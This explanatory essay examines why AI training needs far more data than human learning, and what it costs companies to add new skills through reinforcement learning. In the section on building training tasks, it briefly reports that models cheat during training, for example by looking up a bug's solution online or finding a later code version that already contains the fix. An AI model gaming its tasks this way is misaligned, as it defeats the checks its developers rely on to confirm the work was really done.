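Games show a similar gap. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned the strategy game StarCraft II from 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of play. It then played against itself for about 13,300 years, by the LessWrong post's estimate. A person can become competitive in well under a year.

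For driving, the ratio depends heavily on what counts as practice. A teenager needs about 20 hours, or 600 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's cars have driven some 200 million miles by themselves, about 300,000 times as far, and Tesla's customers have covered 10 billion with its supervised self-driving software, about 17 million times as far. But the teenager has also spent 16 years watching things move. If all those waking hours count as practice, the ratios fall to about 70 for Waymo and 3,600 for Tesla. Patel, who also counts those years, estimates a gap of at least 1,000 to 10,000 times. All these ratios are rough, since a company may not train on every mile its cars drive, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

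### Evolution and the senses

A newborn brain may resemble a pretrained model, with evolution having already done the most demanding part of the training. Patel objects that the genome is too small for this. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. The genome is actually even smaller, about 750 megabytes, because each of its 3 billion base pairs carries two bits. So it cannot contain a trained network, though it could contain a good design for one and good rules for training it.

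Those rules might include the signals that the brain learns from, such as hunger, pain, social approval and curiosity. The researcher Adam Marblestone argues that these were evolution's most important contribution. There is some experimental evidence that curiosity helps learning. Agent57, a program that received extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on every game in a set of 57 Atari games. One of them was Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must do many things right before scoring. A curiosity reward is easy to copy because it takes little code, but drives tuned to human social life would be harder.

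Patel adds that evolution cannot explain why a model still needs so much data for each new skill after pretraining, when an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. This is a good point about how companies add skills to a model's weights, but Patel offers no measurement. If learning within a session counts, the LessWrong post has a counterexample in frontier models, which can often use an unfamiliar programming interface correctly after reading the documentation once.

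Another proposal is that children receive far more data than a word count suggests, because they also see, hear and touch. Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second, deliver about 1.15 million gigabytes in a child's 16,000 waking hours by the age of four. That is 57 times the text in a training set of 10 trillion tokens. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* corrects several of these inputs. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest about 10 bits per fibre per second, not 10 bytes, and the two eyes see much the same scene. Even after assuming a larger, modern training set and allowing for the predictability of text, the post finds that the eyes of a 12-year-old have delivered about 15 times as much information as a frontier text corpus, so by this count people do not learn from less data than AI does.

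But most of what reaches the eye is repetitive. Someone who sits at a desk for an hour receives billions of bits and learns very little from them. Gwern notes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that attempts to measure an image's content usually find the equivalent of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. Patel estimates that all the senses together take in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would greatly narrow the data gap between people and AI but not close it.

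Patel, Gwern and Steven Byrnes all reply by pointing to blind and deaf people. Byrnes believes that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, yet that people born blind, and even deafblind people, are about as intelligent as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant. Gwern, more cautiously, says that deaf and blind people do much worse at language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence. None of the three cites a study. If they are broadly right, the volume of sense data can't explain why people learn well. But a deafblind child still handles objects, moves around and gets responses from other people, so a small amount of such experience might teach as much as a great deal of text.

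### What people already know

A person who tries a new video game has seen ladders, keys and fires before. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this experience helps. They built a browser game in which a figure must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry creature. Then they made versions with different pictures but the same layout, rules and shortest solution, and recruited 120 players for each. They did not tell the players the goal.

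| What the researchers changed | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes |
| Objects became plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space looked like ladders and platforms | 4.7 minutes |
| Dangerous things looked pleasant, and useful things dangerous | 6.1 minutes |
| Platforms and ladders no longer looked alike | 7.6 minutes |
| Decoy blocks hid where the objects were | 7.7 minutes |
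| All the visual cues about objects disappeared together | 20 minutes |

In the hardest version, the average number of deaths rose from 3.3 to 40, and players explored almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. Players also had a 30-minute time limit, so the 20-minute average may understate the difficulty.

Prior knowledge therefore made people about eleven times faster. Dubey and colleagues also compared people with a reinforcement learning program, using a smaller game because the main one was too large for such programs. People finished the small game with about 3,000 key presses, and with about 6,500 once the researchers had disguised it. The program needed about 4 million either way. Disguising the game cut the human advantage from about 1,300 times to about 600, so prior knowledge explains part of the gap with AI.

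That is a small part of the gap, but the disguise made only a little of the players' knowledge useless. They still expected things to fall, knew that the left arrow moves a figure left, and could remember where they had been. Nobody can remove everything a person has learned, so experiments of this kind can't measure how fast a person would learn from nothing.

If people learn quickly because they already know a lot, they must have acquired that knowledge from something, and a childhood supplies only 200 million words plus whatever the senses add. A pretrained language model has seen far more text, so it should have rich prior knowledge too. According to the LessWrong post, it does, and this is why such models often pick up a new notation from one example. On this account, a teenager's 20 hours of driving should be compared with the further training of an experienced system, not with the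 whole training of a new one. This doesn't explain why a model needs so much more data to build up that experience.

### Rehearsal and planning

People also go over past events and imagine future ones, so they can learn many lessons from one real experience. In AI this is called model-based reinforcement learning. The system learns to predict the results of its actions, then uses those predictions to practise or plan.

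EfficientZero V2 (2024) learns a predictive model of a game, searches ahead in that model for good moves, and re-examines old experience as its skill improves. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reports that after about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its median score was 1.29 and its mean 2.43, on a scale where the human benchmark is 1. It beat the human score on 15 of the games, even though it started without any knowledge of the world. But it failed badly on others. In Private Eye, a detective game with rare rewards, it scored 100 against about 70,000 for people. So an existing algorithm can learn games that depend on fast reactions about as quickly as people do, but does badly where a player must explore for a long time without any reward. Prior knowledge about keys, doors and clues should help most in those games.

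Dreamer 4 (2025) applied the idea to a more complex world. It learned to predict Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, then practised entirely inside its predictions until it could collect diamonds. It did better than earlier systems trained on a hundred times as much data. Language model training has no close equivalent. In RLVR, the model acts in the real task setting, which for code usually takes less compute than predicting how that setting would respond.

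Byrnes doubts that these systems explain human learning. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if later work showed that it needed a real simulator for only 100 of those games and could play the rest using an internal model, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million figure important. A person playing chess in her head is not attending to the world, so mental games also use up her waking hours.

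The size of the language gap supports Byrnes. A brain that takes in 2,000 words an hour would have to rehearse 100 million words in the same hour, or nearly 28,000 a second, to make up a factor of 50,000, and each repetition would have to teach it as much as a new word. One commenter on the post suggested that most mental simulation might be unconscious and far faster than real experience. Byrnes finds that implausible, and nobody has measured it.

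### What a bigger network would save

Perhaps people learn well because their brains are big, since larger networks learn more from each example. The brain has 100 to 150 trillion connections. Patel puts frontier models at about 5 trillion weights, and the LessWrong post uses a rumoured 10 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If a connection is roughly equivalent to a weight, which is very uncertain, the brain is 10 to 30 times larger than these models.

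A formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the DeepMind paper that introduced the model Chinchilla, gives an estimate of how much size can save. The researchers trained more than 400 models and measured the loss of each, which is a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. They then fitted this formula:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few weights, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. A, B, α and β are fitted to the measurements, and the published exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

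Suppose a company has a fixed amount of computing and divides it as well as possible between weights and data. Computing is roughly proportional to N × D, so 1% more weights means 1% fewer tokens. The extra weights lower the size penalty by α% of its value, and the missing tokens raise the data penalty by β% of its value. At the best division these two changes cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size penalty is therefore β/α times the data penalty. With the published exponents, that ratio is 0.82, so the two penalties add up to 1.82 times the data penalty.

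Now give the model unlimited weights. The size penalty vanishes, so the data penalty can grow to 1.82 times its old value before the loss is back where it was. Because that penalty is proportional to 1/D^β, the amount of data can shrink by this factor:

(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

The answer doesn't depend on A, B or E, so it is the same for small and large models. An infinitely large network would need about 8.5 times less data, but the gap between AI and people is at least 50,000-fold.

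The exact exponents matter little. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a figure and found that the published fit was poor, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. In *Skaling* (2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues fitted a revised formula that raises the sum of the two penalties to a further power, so the benefit of adding weights depends on the amount of data, and vice versa. The same calculation works for their formula because the extra power applies equally before and after the change.

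| Source of the exponents | α | β | Data saved by unlimited weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, on an existing set of runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, on their own runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

The reduction in data is smaller for a brain of finite size. With either of the first two sets of exponents, a network 15 times larger than a compute-optimal one would need about a quarter as much data.

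The calculation assumes that the model started from the best split of computing between model size and data, which is around 20 tokens per weight. Companies often train small models on far more tokens than that, because small models are cheaper to run. At 2,000 tokens per weight, the model's small size becomes the main limit and the formula gives a saving of 140 to 180 times, though most of this only undoes the excess of tokens. Patel's figures for the largest models, about 5 trillion weights and up to 100 trillion tokens, work out at 20 tokens per weight or less, so the lower limit applies to them. Self-driving cars are closer to the case of small models trained on many tokens. According to the LessWrong post, Tesla's current onboard computer has room for at most about 32 billion weights, thousands of times fewer than the brain's connections, and this is a major reason why driving takes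 so much data.

The formula also assumes that the model sees each piece of text once and that developers use one standard training recipe. A different recipe could have a different curve. The formula is least reliable for the kind of model in the calculation. Videau and colleagues found that the formula's errors are largest where model size and the amount of data are most out of balance, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that its predictions get worse the further it is extrapolated.

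Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. That is probably true, but we can't use the formula to measure how far apart the curves are. It compares models that predict text equally well, and even small language models from several years ago predict the next token better than people do. A 12-year-old understands a great deal but could never match a frontier model's loss.

### Training on a child's share of text

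Until recently, developers had little reason to use data sparingly because new text was easy to get. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) reports that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing used for pretraining quadruples each year. Researchers have therefore begun to ask how much a model can learn from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing.

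The obvious method is to reuse the same text. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), work from 2023 found that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text, but the benefit fades quickly after that. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) found that with a fixed stock of text, the best possible training run stops improving at about the point where a repeated token is worth half as much as a new one.

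Kim and colleagues trained their models on 200 million tokens, the same as Patel's figure for a whole childhood. With the standard recipe, too many passes over the text or too many weights made the models worse, because they memorised the text and stopped finding patterns that hold elsewhere. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. Much stronger weight decay fixed this. Weight decay is a setting that keeps pulling every weight towards zero, so that the model retains only well-supported patterns. The best value for the largest models was over 30 times the usual one. With this change, performance improved steadily with model size.

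Next they trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. Each model learns somewhat different patterns, so their average predicts better than any one of them. The standard recipe's best loss was 3.75. According to curves fitted to the measurements, strong weight decay would lower this to 3.43 with unlimited weights, and ensembles would lower it to 3.17 with unlimited weights and unlimited members. A single small model, which takes less compute to run, kept 83% of an eight-model ensemble's advantage when trained partly on text from that ensemble.

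Other work supports the idea that training on scarce data requires different settings. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found that strong weight decay hurts when a model sees its text once but helps when data is scarce and computing power is plentiful. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also found that weight decay had to be much higher as repetition increased. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that smaller batches, where the model adjusts its weights after fewer examples, work better when text is repeated.

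Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) went further in *q0*, making up to 960 passes in total over only 100 million tokens. They saved many versions of a model during training, trained each new version partly to imitate the one before, and combined the versions' predictions using learned weights.

| Experiment | Text available | Method | Data saved | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 200 million tokens | One large model, strong weight decay | 2.1 times | A tuned recipe that already repeats the text |
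| Kim and colleagues | 200 million tokens | Five large models | 3.75 times | The same recipe |
| Kim and colleagues | 200 million tokens | Unlimited models of unlimited size (extrapolated) | 5.2 times | The same recipe |
| Kim and colleagues | 4 billion tokens of mathematics, for a pretrained model | Smaller batches, repetition, eight models | 17.5 times | The standard recipe on 73 billion tokens |
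| Mandal and colleagues | 100 million tokens | Many saved versions, 960 passes | 12.9 times | A series of reference models |

The rows use different baselines, so ranking them or multiplying them together would be misleading. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect the savings to persist beyond that, but a frontier training run is thousands of times larger.

Researchers found these savings within about a year with fairly simple changes, but the savings are tiny compared with 50,000. The system that Mandal and colleagues built was trained on about as many words as a 12-year-old has heard. It answered 49% of the questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of grade-school science on which guessing would give about 25%. The comparison with a child is still unequal, because the system couldn't see, handle objects or ask anyone questions as it learned.

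Entrants in the BabyLM contests train language models on at most about 100 million words, roughly what a child has encountered by age 13. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reports that entries improved little when they put easy text first, although a popular idea is that children learn well because adults give them easy material first.

Artificial text can also reduce the amount of real text a model needs. The same post describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model on pairs of related documents, had it write new documents from old ones, and added these to the training text. This improved question answering by up to about 60% as much as 20 times more real text would have. Like ensembles and repetition, the method saves data by using more computing on each real example.

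### Byrnes and the case for a missing algorithm

The LessWrong post concludes that most of the data gap comes from unfair comparisons, and that familiar methods such as predictive world models, replay, synthetic data and larger networks can mostly close the rest. Because these methods require computing power, the post predicts that data-efficient systems will need more of it than frontier systems use now. It argues against Byrnes, who has guessed that human-level AI could be trained from scratch on something like one consumer gaming chip.

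Byrnes replied that his guess rests mainly on estimates of how much computing the brain does. He also agreed that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with a company's whole training set, and proposed a fairer test. An existing general learning algorithm would spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then get 30 hours in real cars with little instruction. He argues that no existing algorithm could then drive like a person. If one could, he says, somebody would already have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

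The last step is the weakest, because a company with millions of miles of recordings has little reason to build a system that manages without them, and such a system might not fit in a car. The post makes the second point, and gives about a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2, perhaps with some ordinary additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience. That is still several hundred times more driving than Byrnes's test allows. The post also acknowledges that researchers lack some ideas about how to train a world model whose knowledge carries over to new situations during use.

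After that concession, the post's author and Byrnes disagree less than it first appears. Both think current language models lack model-based reinforcement learning of the kind the brain probably uses. The post's author expects the missing parts to resemble today's methods, while Byrnes expects an algorithm that nobody has found. Byrnes grants that one could coherently describe the brain as a language model with 100 trillion weights, but he rejects the description because brains keep learning, plan with world models, don't learn by pure imitation, and have circuits that look nothing like a transformer's layers.

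Gwern doubts that the brain has a better architecture or learning rule than artificial neural networks. Researchers have proposed many learning rules that real neurons could follow, but none has clearly outperformed the standard method for training artificial networks. Human brains also look like enlarged primate brains, with no obvious new mechanism. Gwern speculatively proposes training enormously oversized networks on small, carefully chosen datasets, with strong regularisation (such as weight decay) and very large adjustments at each step. These networks would perform poorly for most of their training, then suddenly improve as they settled into a solution that generalises as people do. Kim and colleagues' results with large models and strong weight decay fit the first half of this idea, but no one has shown the sudden improvement at frontier scale.

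The size of the unexplained gap depends mostly on how much sense data counts. If only words count, and if the 12.9-fold saving from the smallest experiments held for the largest models, people would still need 4,000 to 40,000 times less data than those models. If a childhood of sense data is worth 10 to 100 billion tokens, that factor falls to between 8 and 800. The case of deafblind people is a reason to prefer the range of 4,000 to 40,000, but the evidence about them rests on general impressions.

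Even the lower range is fairly good evidence that people learn in some way that standard pretraining does not reproduce, because using a larger network and more passes over the text does not reproduce it either. It is much weaker evidence that people learn through a fundamentally different mechanism. Given the same hours of play as people, EfficientZero V2 matched them on more than half of its games using methods that researchers already understand, and no one has tried those methods on language at the scale of a frontier model. The gap also does not prove that a general AI would have to learn as people do, since a company can spread the cost of one inefficient training run over all its users. Spreading the cost works for code, where data is plentiful, but not for fields such as election campaigns, where data is scarce.

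## What it costs to train one more skill

Programming has plenty of users and data, so a company can spend heavily on teaching it to a model and still make a profit. The efficiency view is right only if the cost of adding a skill is low enough, or falls fast enough, to make thousands of less popular skills profitable too. AI companies keep most of their training costs secret, but their suppliers have revealed enough prices for a rough estimate.

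### How a company adds a skill

Suppose a model is bad at pivot tables, which summarize spreadsheet data such as revenue by region. The company has to notice this through its own tests or customers' complaints, and decide that it is worth fixing. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter. One founder told them that the big AI companies concentrate on work that is valuable and easy to measure, which is why demand for office tasks has grown so much after an early focus on mathematics and code.

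The company then hires experts, often through a supplier such as Mercor, to write tasks, each consisting of an instruction and a grader. For a pivot table, the grader can be a program that compares the result with a correct one. Where no single answer is correct, experts write a rubric listing what a good answer should contain, and they or another language model grade the answers. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes how Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, does this work for Mercor. She asks the model about cases from her own practice, both as a worried parent would and in the jargon of an intake form. When an answer is misleading, alarmist or unsafe, she writes what it should have contained.

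Engineers meanwhile build the RL environment, in this case a working copy of Excel, which can serve hundreds of tasks. Because RLVR compares attempts at the same task, the model learns nothing if every attempt passes or every one fails. Several interviewees therefore wanted a starting pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model passes about 70% of the time.

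The engineers must also stop the model from cheating. A model asked to fix a bug may look up the solution online or find a later version of the code that already contains the fix. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to close such loopholes.

Finally, the company adds the new tasks to the training mixture for its next model. It can also use successful attempts as examples for the model to imitate at an earlier stage of training. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, OpenAI has bought replicas of hundreds of websites, which it can reuse for later models without paying again.

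### What the parts cost

Most of the people Barber and Denain interviewed put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. Prices in China are similar. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the Chinese data industry, lists prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a record of one user's actions in an app and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of work.

The computing used to train a model on a task can cost more than the task itself. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) expected a model to make 64 attempts at a hard task, using 500,000 tokens each. At $15 per million tokens, that comes to $480. If a company uses the task in five training runs, the computing costs $2,400. They argue that a company spending this much on computing would be foolish to save money with a badly made $100 task. They sell RL environments, so they benefit if companies believe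 this, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

| Item | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Replica of a website | about $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| Good replica of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One task with its grader | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Exclusive use of a task or environment | 4–5 times the usual price | Barber and Denain |
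| Record of one user's actions | about $150–440 | 硅星人Pro |
| Complete record of a piece of work | about $1,500 | 硅星人Pro |
| Computing for one hard task, five uses | about $2,400 | Erdil and colleagues |

At these prices, one more skill would cost roughly $1.3 million to $2.5 million if it needs one replica and 500 tasks. The replica costs $20,000 to $300,000, the tasks cost $100,000 to $1 million, and the computing costs $1.2 million. The figure of 500 tasks is only an illustration, since no company has published how many tasks a typical skill takes. A billion dollars a year would pay for 400 to 760 skills. That is plenty for the most common office work, but very few if every occupation has hundreds of skills of its own and training on one does little to improve the others.

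The industry is growing very quickly. Gold reports that the data firm PitchBook estimated expert training of this kind to be worth at least $17 billion in early 2026. Sacra's *Mercor*, a profile of the supplier, puts its annualised revenue at $3 billion at the end of October 2026, up from $760 million ten months earlier. 茄子 (2026), summarising an article by The Information, reports that about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, and that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to the experts. Cheaper chips do not reduce the cost of paying experts.

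Rising revenue fits both views, because companies may be buying more skills or paying more for each one. Erdil and colleagues predicted that the price per task would rise, since longer attempts need more computing and justify more careful work. If so, prices will rise even as training becomes more efficient, though harder tasks may also teach more valuable skills.

### A billion tasks

A simple calculation shows how many tasks a company could use if tasks were free. A data centre that draws one gigawatt of power holds roughly 400,000 advanced AI chips and costs about $12 billion a year, so three months cost $3 billion. Providers charge something like $10 for a million tokens of output from a large model. Suppose that a task takes 16 attempts of 20,000 tokens each:

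$3 billion ÷ $10 per million tokens = 300 trillion tokens

16 × 20,000 tokens ≈ 300,000 tokens per task

300 trillion ÷ 300,000 = 1 billion tasks

Each task would use about $3 of computing. The result depends most on the number of tokens per task. The hard tasks that Erdil and colleagues describe use 32 million tokens each, 100 times as many as assumed here, which would cut the number of tasks from a billion to under 10 million.

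The calculation also assumes that one training run uses the whole gigawatt, but companies use most of their research computing for experiments and generating data. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, about 10% of it on the final runs for the models it released. The price of $10 per million tokens causes an error in the opposite direction, because it includes the provider's profit and so overstates what a company pays for its own computing.

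| Tokens per task | Share of the gigawatt | Number of tasks | Computing per task | Cost of buying the tasks at $200–2,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320,000 | All | 940 million | $3.20 | $190 billion to $1.9 trillion |
| 320,000 | A tenth | 94 million | $3.20 | $19 billion to $190 billion |
| 32 million | All | 9.4 million | $320 | $1.9 billion to $19 billion |
| 32 million | A tenth | 940,000 | $320 | $190 million to $1.9 billion |

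Short tasks would cost at least 60 times as much as the computing, while long tasks would cost about as much as the computing. Actual purchases are far below a billion tasks. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over a year, which would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) similarly calculates that $1 billion would buy 10 million environments at $100 each or 100,000 at $10,000.

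A company that runs short of tasks can't keep repeating the ones it has, because the model soon passes them nearly every time and stops learning from them. Money isn't the main obstacle to getting more. OpenAI is projected to spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026, so the large AI companies could pay for many more tasks if enough good ones were available. Suppliers told Barber and Denain that they can find experts fairly easily but struggle to manage them, check their work, and make sure they aren't secretly using a language model to write the tasks.

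Defects are common even in well-known task sets. According to 硅星人Pro, OpenAI stopped using the coding test SWE-bench Verified after a check of 138 of its problems found serious faults in 59.4%. It also reports that some AI companies now measure how much each batch of data improves a model and blacklist suppliers whose data is badly flawed.

If AI could write good tasks, short ones might cost a few dollars instead of hundreds, and the billion would be within reach. A task writer needs to know enough to pose a problem and recognise a solution, which is often easier than solving it. But the writer also has to notice when a model has learned a trick that works only in the copy of Excel, which takes some knowledge of real accounting. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that people already use AI to make replicas of websites that are too buggy to use. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research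 expects AI to help more and more with this work, without suddenly taking it over. Even gradual help would support the efficiency view, because it would reduce the part of the cost that better chips don't.

### How little a pass or a fail reveals

Even a billion tasks would give a model surprisingly little information. Toby Ord explains why in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025) by comparing RLVR with pretraining.

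In pretraining, the model sees the right answer after every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information. A model that knows how common each token is needs only about 11 bits, and one that has also learned to use the preceding text needs about 3. So for most of pretraining, each token can teach the model up to about 3 bits. In RLVR, as Patel also points out, a whole attempt yields at most one bit. For 20,000 tokens, the comparison is:

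Pretraining: 20,000 × 3 = 60,000 bits

RLVR: at most 1 bit

The difference is larger for hard tasks. At a pass rate of 2%, the average result conveys only 0.14 bits, so pretraining offers more than 400,000 times as much information. When each attempt takes a million tokens, which Ord considers realistic for tasks that take a person an hour or more, pretraining offers at least 3 million times as much. Training on these results also makes it hard to improve the reliability of a good model, because the model nearly always passes and each result therefore conveys very little.

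The billion-task run would consist of 15 billion attempts, so its results would contain at most 15 billion bits of information, or just under 2 gigabytes. Pretraining would get that much information from about 5 billion tokens of text, which is 1/2,000 of a 10-trillion-token training set.

Ord emphasises that these figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less from either method. Graders can also give partial credit, which conveys more than one bit, but Ord doubts that a model could get more than a few useful bits from a finer score.

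A more serious objection is that some bits are worth much more than others. Much of what a model learns in pretraining is the exact wording of hasty comments, while a pass or fail result is always about the task being trained. A pretrained model may also know a thousand ways to approach a problem, and picking the best one takes only 10 bits. This would explain why reinforcement learning has improved mathematics and programming so much even though it provides so little information. It would also mean that RLVR takes little compute when pretraining has already supplied the parts of a skill, and a great deal when it has not.

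Ord also suggests that the shortage of information does little harm to the skills a company trains directly, because the company can run as many attempts as it needs, but leaves the model with a narrower range of other skills. Earlier models often had abilities their makers had not planned, and he expects RLVR to produce fewer of these. This is a hypothesis about how far skills carry over, and counting bits can't show whether it is true.

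### The price of another large gain

In *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, Ord also estimates how quickly the returns to reinforcement learning (RL) diminish. He compares using more computing power to train a model longer with RL and using it to let the finished model think longer about each problem. On a mathematics test, OpenAI's published curves show that 100 times more thinking raised scores from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL training raised them only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL training.

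Ord then estimates that another improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more reinforcement learning (RL) training. Each such step had taken about 100 times more computing for pretraining, which other researchers consider roughly equivalent to 1,000 times more thinking, and RL needs twice as many powers of ten as thinking does. He believes that companies had already made one millionfold increase by October 2025 and could afford it because they started with almost no RL training. Once RL training costs as much as pretraining, another increase of that size would make the whole training bill about a million times larger, which is impossible for the foreseeable future.

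Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions how reliable these curves are, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis and plotted few data points. Algorithms have also improved. In one comparison at much smaller scale, a better RL method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. OpenAI also had little reason to use computing efficiently when RL was a tiny part of its computing budget. Better and more varied tasks may have made the curve steeper still.

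The shortage of information also can't explain the shallow curve by itself. If RL were always 60,000 times less informative than pretraining, it would need 60,000 times more compute at every level of skill, but each further tenfold increase in compute would bring the same gain as before. Returns diminish faster only if the disadvantage grows, which it probably does, because harder tasks need longer attempts and still end in a single pass or fail.

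Reinforcement learning has continued to produce large improvements since Ord wrote. His figure is best read as an estimate of what it would take to repeat the 2025 method, changing only the amount of computing. Read this way, it is a good argument against relying on bigger training runs alone. It is less relevant to the efficiency view, which also expects better methods and tasks.

### How fast training is getting cheaper

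Epoch AI's survey of software progress found that, in most published estimates, the computing needed for a given level of capability falls severalfold each year. These estimates are very uncertain, with error ranges stretching from 1.1 to 300 times a year. The survey author's best guess is 10 times a year, including the stages after pretraining, with the true rate probably between 2 and 50. At 10 times a year, training would move down one row of the earlier coverage table every year if the cost of experts and environments fell just as fast.

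Training costs fell more slowly in one concrete case. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares GPT-2, which cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat cost $73 to train seven years later, so the cost fell by a factor of 600, or about 2.5 times a year. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, better use of the hardware 2.5, and better data 8. He chose these numbers as a plausible way to make up the total and did not measure them separately.

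Byrnes's largest factor is data, as Beren Millidge would predict. Researchers have since run a small version of the test Millidge proposed. They took one public training recipe and one public collection of web text for each period between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. Over the six years, better data reduced the computing needed 12-fold, and better training recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains overlapped, so together they reduced it only about 15-fold, or about 1.57-fold a year.

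This supports Millidge, but only for small models. Careful data selection may help a small network more than a large one, because a small network has little capacity to spare for bad text. Some changes to the model also help only at large scale, so this experiment could not have shown their benefit. And all the data came from existing text, where repeated filtering eventually stops producing improvements.

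The more serious problem for the efficiency view is that these rates describe the cost of reaching a level that some model has already reached. Once a strong model exists, a developer can train a smaller one to imitate it, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT for about 3% of the computing used to train BERT. Distillation quickly makes an existing skill cheap but doesn't help with a skill that no model has. The falling cost of GPT-2's abilities is therefore weak evidence about the cost of the first model that can run a restaurant. A direct test of the efficiency view would need a record of what each new skill cost when a company first trained it, and no company has published one.

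### The change from recurrent networks to transformers

The largest known saving in training language models came from a change of architecture, from recurrent networks to transformers. Before 2017, most language models were recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and keep a running summary of fixed size. The most popular type was the LSTM (long short-term memory). A transformer uses attention instead of a running summary, and during training it can process all the tokens of a text at once.

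Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much computing this change saved. They trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, the largest with 29 million weights, and compared how much computing each needed to predict text equally well. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as a modern transformer to reach a fairly poor level of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

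So the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The reason lies in the formula that fits each kind of network, where *C* is the amount of computing and the floor is the unavoidable loss, called E in the Chinchilla formula:

loss above the floor = a / C^b

If two networks have the same exponent *b*, the more efficient one saves the same percentage of computing at every scale, but if their exponents differ, the ratio between the amounts of computing they need grows without limit as they scale up. For illustration, if one network has *b* = 0.10 and another has *b* = 0.08, the first needs 2^(1/0.10), or about 1,000 times more computing to halve its loss above the floor, and the second needs 2^(1/0.08), or about 5,800 times more. Each halving multiplies the ratio of the second network's computing to the first's by about 5.7.

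Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the amount of computing that a typical notable model used in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers made training 352 times more efficient. Dividing computing better between model size and data, as the Chinchilla researchers recommended, multiplied efficiency by another 3.7, and all the other changes they included multiplied it by only 2.6. Together, these changes made training about 3,360 times more efficient, and the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, so a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained.

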